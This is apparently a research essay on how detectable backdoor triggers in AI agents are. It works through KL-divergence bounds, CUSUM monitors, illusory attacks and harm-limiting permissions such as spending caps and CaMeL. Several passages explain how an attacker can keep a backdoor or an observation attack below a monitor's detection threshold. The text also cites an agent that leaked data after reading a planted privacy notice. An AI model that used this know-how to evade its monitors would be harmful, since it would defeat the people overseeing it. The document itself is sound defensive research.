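KL(Pb‖P0) = Σₜ E[KL(Pb(xₜ | x₁, ..., xₜ₋₁) ‖ P0(xₜ | x₁, ..., xₜ₋₁))].

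Each term compares how the two distributions predict step t, given the run so far. The average E is over triggered runs.

Suppose a trigger raises the average reading of a robot's sensor by 0.14 of its normal standard deviation. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, each reading adds 0.01 nats to the KL divergence between triggered and normal runs. The table shows how well the best possible detector could do with these readings if it knew both the triggered and normal distributions.

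| Readings | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gap between detection rate and false-positive rate | Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.52 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.97 | 98% |

Evidence builds up like this only if each step adds something new. If a yellow square stays in a robot's view for 30 camera frames, nearly all the evidence comes from the first frame, because after that the square is very likely to still be there under both distributions.

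A sequence of ordinary events can add up to strong evidence. The delivery robot's trigger is a closed door, a wet floor and a person with a trolley. Suppose the robot meets one of 100 equally likely events at each step. A defender who knew this trigger and when to expect it would gain ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from each of the three events. The total is 13.8 nats, the same as for the secret six-digit order number.

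### CUSUM and the delay before an alarm

A monitor doesn't normally know when a trigger will appear. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a rule for this situation that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total W, which it updates after every step:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln(Pb(xₜ)/P0(xₜ))).

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. For example, if the log-likelihood ratios of six steps are −0.4, 0.3, −0.6, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, then W is 0, 0.3, 0, 1.1, 2.0 and 3.3. With h = 3, the alarm comes at the sixth step. Because W never falls below zero, a long clean period cannot build up a large negative total that would hide later evidence.

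A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay, a trade-off that the review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats as the central problem of the field. If the defender wants false alarms to be at least γ steps apart on average, h = ln γ is high enough. Once the trigger has changed the distribution, W rises on average by the KL divergence per step, so

delay ≈ ln γ / (KL per step).

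Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM has nearly the smallest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. The formula assumes that the observations are independent and the change is permanent (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*). CUSUM also uses both distributions, so the defender has to know Pb.

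If each step supplies 0.01 nats of evidence and one false alarm is allowed per million steps, the delay is 13.8/0.01, or about 1,380 steps, which is far too late for a trigger that causes harm in one step. Allowing a thousand times as many false alarms would only halve the delay, to about 690 steps. Stronger evidence per step shortens the delay much more. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates that the signals it monitors in a language model supply about 3.5 nats per token once the model starts to hallucinate. At that rate, the delay would be about four tokens with the same false-alarm limit.

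The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. For the sensor, a closer approximation gives a delay of about 820 steps, which is still too late.

Ramtin and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the false-alarm limit can choose a change so slight that the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of ln γ. With false alarms a million steps apart, a change that supplies a millionth of a nat of evidence per step would go unnoticed for roughly 460,000 steps. On the Gaussian sensor, this change is 100 times smaller than the original one but goes unnoticed for more than 500 times as long, so its total effect is over five times as large. A backdoor that diverted a little money from every transaction could exploit this, but one that leaks a password doesn't need to, because it can finish before the evidence builds up.

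### Illusory attacks

The closest formal treatment of detectability over whole runs comes from Franzmeyer and colleagues. They study attackers who alter what an honest agent observes. The agent knows that someone may be attacking it and checks its history of observations and actions for signs of this. An attack is "ε-illusory" if it lowers the agent's reward as much as possible while satisfying

KL(normal runs ‖ attacked runs) ≤ ε.

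Both distributions describe runs as the agent sees them, which may differ from what really happens. If ε is zero, the attack is "perfect", and no test of the agent's observations and actions can detect it.

The definition comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. In 1998, Christian Cachin measured the security of a hiding method by the KL divergence between innocent material and material with a hidden message. Franzmeyer and colleagues put the two distributions in the same order as Cachin, the reverse of the order in the delay formula.

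For a detector with false-positive rate f and detection rate d, the bound implies

f ln(f/d) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − d)) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.02 and a false-positive rate of 3%, a detector can catch at most 7.7% of attacked runs when it judges each run separately. If the attacker repeats the attack in 50 independent runs, the total divergence can reach 1 nat, and a detector that pools the runs can do much better. An attack can be repeated indefinitely without becoming detectable only if it is perfect, meaning ε = 0.

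#### The one-step example

In the earlier example with two starting states, an attacker who lies about the second state only half the time carries out a perfect attack. Three combinations of true and reported state are then equally likely.

| True state | State the agent sees | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| First | Second | 1/3 |
| Second | First | 1/3 |
| Second | Second | 1/3 |

The agent still sees the two states with their usual probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but what it sees is wrong two thirds of the time, so its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6. (The return would be 1/3 if every correct action earned 1 and every wrong one earned 0. Rewards of 2 for a correct action in the first state and 0.5 in the second would produce the reported figures.)

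If the attacker always lies, each run supplies 0.23 nats of evidence, which adds up to 13.8 nats after about 60 runs. The perfect attack supplies no evidence, as long as the agent never learns its reward. A monitor with access to the rewards could detect that they had fallen.

#### A correction

If the KL divergence is zero, a detector's false-positive rate and miss rate add up to 1. The paper states that both rates are 1/2, but they can differ. A detector that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1, and one that flags 3% of runs at random has rates of 3% and 97%. The paper's conclusion is still correct, because no detector can do better than guessing.

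#### Tests with a detector and with people

Franzmeyer and colleagues attacked agents in four simulated control tasks. The agents used PEDM, the prediction-error detector, with a CUSUM rule that added up its anomaly scores. The rule used these scores instead of likelihood ratios because a defender doesn't know the distribution of attacked runs. The threshold was meant to flag 3% of clean runs.

The table gives the share of runs flagged, followed by the agent's average reward.

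| Task | No attack | Older attack (SA-MDP) | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pole on a cart | 3.2% / 500 | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 | 3.1% / 30 |
| Pendulum | 3.2% / −189 | 100% / −1,387 | 3.6% / −980 | 3.0% / −1,205 |
| One-legged runner | 2.8% / 958 | 95.6% / −762 | 1.6% / −261 | 3.1% / 679 |
| Two-legged runner | 3.1% / 2,595 | 100% / −1,644 | 0% / −241 | 2.9% / 6 |

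The detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as clean runs, as the theory predicts. Making an attack undetectable usually made it less effective. For example, the one-legged runner lost only 29% of its reward under the perfect attack.

The results for the learned attacks are less general. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned these attacks to this detector's sensitivity. In the control tasks they also penalised an average prediction error instead of computing the KL divergence, so the low detection rates don't show that the attacks stayed within a known ε. PEDM, which scores steps one at a time, is also weak against anomalies that develop over time. For the two-legged runner, the detector flagged 3.1% of the clean runs but none of the attacked ones. The attacked runs evidently looked too normal, and a different test might have detected that.

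Ten people watched short clips of the cart and the pendulum and marked any that looked different from an introductory video. They marked 34% of the clean clips, 32% of those with an illusory attack and more than 80% of those with older attacks. The study was small, and some clips were only ten frames long. People with more time or training might do better.

### Why illusory attacks do not settle the question for backdoors

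An illusory attack deceives an agent that has no backdoor, so the attacker usually has to control its observations for much of the run. The agent still acts as well as it can on those observations, which limits the harm that an undetectable attack can do. A backdoored agent already contains the harmful behaviour, and one event may be enough to start it, so the attacker can cause a great deal of harm while changing very little of what the agent observes.

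An illusory attack can hide the consequences of the agent's mistakes by continuing to show it false observations, but a backdoored robot that drops a box will normally see the box on the floor afterwards, unless the attacker also controls its camera. Backdoors can therefore be harder to detect before they activate but easier afterwards.

The ε bound also gives odd results for rare triggers. If triggered runs are ordinary runs that happen to contain a one-in-a-million event, KL(P0‖Pb) is infinite, as with the order numbers. The trigger is then maximally detectable by this measure, yet a defender who doesn't know the event may have no way of recognising it.

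If the attacker uses the trigger in only 1% of runs, a defender might instead compare clean runs with the mixture of triggered and untriggered ones. The divergence, taken in the same order, is then only about 0.01 nats, so the attack is almost undetectable by this measure, even though a defender who knows the trigger can flag every triggered run with almost no false alarms. Anyone defining detectability therefore has to state which runs are compared and what the defender knows.

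### What a theory would have to specify

Suppose the trigger is complete at step τ and the harm occurs m steps later. Let B be the set of backdoors and triggers that the attacker might use. For an alarm rule that flags at most a share α of clean runs, the number that matters is the worst case

min over b in B of Pb(alarm before step τ + m).

A theory of trigger detectability would find the highest value the defender can reach with any available rule. If this maximum is no more than α, the defender can do no better than raising alarms at random. The maximum depends on what the defender knows, when the harm occurs and how much evidence appears before and after activation.

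#### What the defender knows

Vyas and colleagues point out that a defender has to notice the trigger before the agent acts, without knowing what to look for. In the delivery robot example, if the defender knows only that the trigger is three events in a row, there are a million possible sequences. Allowing for all of them raises the evidence needed by ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, which cancels all the evidence from seeing the right one.

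The theory must also specify whether the defender can query the agent, read its weights or only watch it work, because a limit for one kind of defender may not apply to another. Access to the weights may help a lot, but if the backdoor is cryptographic, the defender may be unable to extract what they contain in any feasible time.

#### When the harm occurs

A monitor has to detect the trigger before the harm occurs, however short its average delay. If an agent fails after seven bad steps, the typical minimum in Guo and Huang's Atari games, a monitor would need about 2 nats per step, 200 times what the sensor provides, to gather 13.8 nats in time. If an agent leaks a password in a single tool call, there is no time to gather evidence after activation, so the monitor has to find enough in the trigger or the proposed call.

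Some harm can be undone. If a monitor detects a mistaken bank transfer an hour later, the bank may still be able to reverse it, so the deadline for detection is later than for a leaked password. The theory could define the deadline as the last moment when someone can still prevent or reverse the damage.

#### Evidence before and after activation

Suppose the robot's backdoor makes it enter a corridor that it would otherwise enter only once in 1,000 times in the same situation. A defender who knows that entering this corridor might signal an attack gains ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of evidence without knowing the trigger. If the robot still has to drive past a particular window to do any harm, the monitor may have time to stop it. If entering the corridor is itself the harm, the evidence comes too late unless the monitor checks the move before the robot makes it.

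It also matters which agent produced the clean runs. If the same backdoored agent produced both the clean and triggered runs, it responds to any given history in the same way in both. Someone who knew both distributions and had seen the observations would therefore learn nothing more from the actions. A real defender can still learn from the actions, because they help show which event activated the backdoor. If the clean runs come from an honest agent instead, harmful actions provide evidence beyond what is in the observations.

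### Partial answers

Christiano and colleagues provide a theory for a defender with white-box access. Their game uses a function with one input, but that input could be an agent's whole history and the output its next action. They suggest extending the theory to functions with numerical outputs, which could represent the probability of an action.

The attacker and defender in the game share a fixed distribution of inputs, but an agent's actions affect which histories it encounters later. An agent also makes many decisions in a run, so the theory would have to limit false alarms over all of them.

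Russo and Proutiere (2022), whom Franzmeyer and colleagues cite, study how detectable an attack is when it alters the actions of a small control system. Such an attack is closer to a backdoor in one respect, because the harm enters through the actions. Hu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that, in systems of several language-model agents, total variation distance limits what a monitor can detect from the part of the system it sees.

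Christiano and colleagues specify the defender's access to the model, Franzmeyer and colleagues deal with whole runs, and Hu and Wang deal with a limited view. None of these theories combines an unknown trigger, a compromised agent and a deadline for preventing harm.

### Limiting harm when detection fails

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that defenders should not rely on detection alone. They describe "undetectable threats", in which the available observations may not be enough to distinguish harmful coordination between agents from harmless behaviour. They propose restricting the agents' permissions, resources, shared data and ways of interacting, so that an undetected attack can do only limited damage.

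Suppose a purchasing agent can spend at most $50 per order and place at most 20 orders a day without human approval. An attacker who activates its backdoor can waste at most $1,000 a day, however well the trigger blends in. Limits can also make a slow detector useful, because without them the agent could lose everything in the first step. If an agent can lose at most $1 per step, a detector with an average delay of 1,380 steps keeps the average loss to about $1,380.

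Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent leaked data despite two guardrails. A rule that let the agent send data only to approved addresses would have blocked the leak even if the privacy notice that triggered it went undetected.

The survey also describes CaMeL, a system that protects agents from malicious instructions in the documents they read. One language model turns the user's request into a plan, and another reads untrusted data but cannot use tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against security rules. According to the survey, CaMeL stopped nearly all such attacks in a standard test, and the agent's performance on its tasks stayed similar. However, the test did not involve backdoored models. A trigger in the user's own request could still corrupt the plan, and the security rules would then have to block any harmful tool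 call.

Permissions for individual tools may not be enough. Reading a file and sending a message may each be legitimate, but doing one after the other can leak the file. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call judging whole sequences of tool calls in context an open research problem. It resembles the detection problem that permissions were meant to avoid. Strict limits also make agents less useful. In deciding which actions need human approval, the survey recommends paying special attention to whether the harm can be undone.

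Limiting how much information agents can exchange may not be enough either. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that even a tiny leak can do great harm, so systems may need to limit harm directly.

The survey's case depends partly on how hard these threats are to detect, which it sometimes overstates. It lists encrypted backdoors as "information-theoretically undetectable", although their secrecy rests on cryptography that a defender with unlimited computing time could break. It also defers a formal treatment of undetectable threats to later work. Its lead author co-wrote the illusory-attack paper, so the two are not independent sources. The practical argument holds up better, because a limit on spending or data access works whether a trigger is impossible to detect or the monitor missed it.
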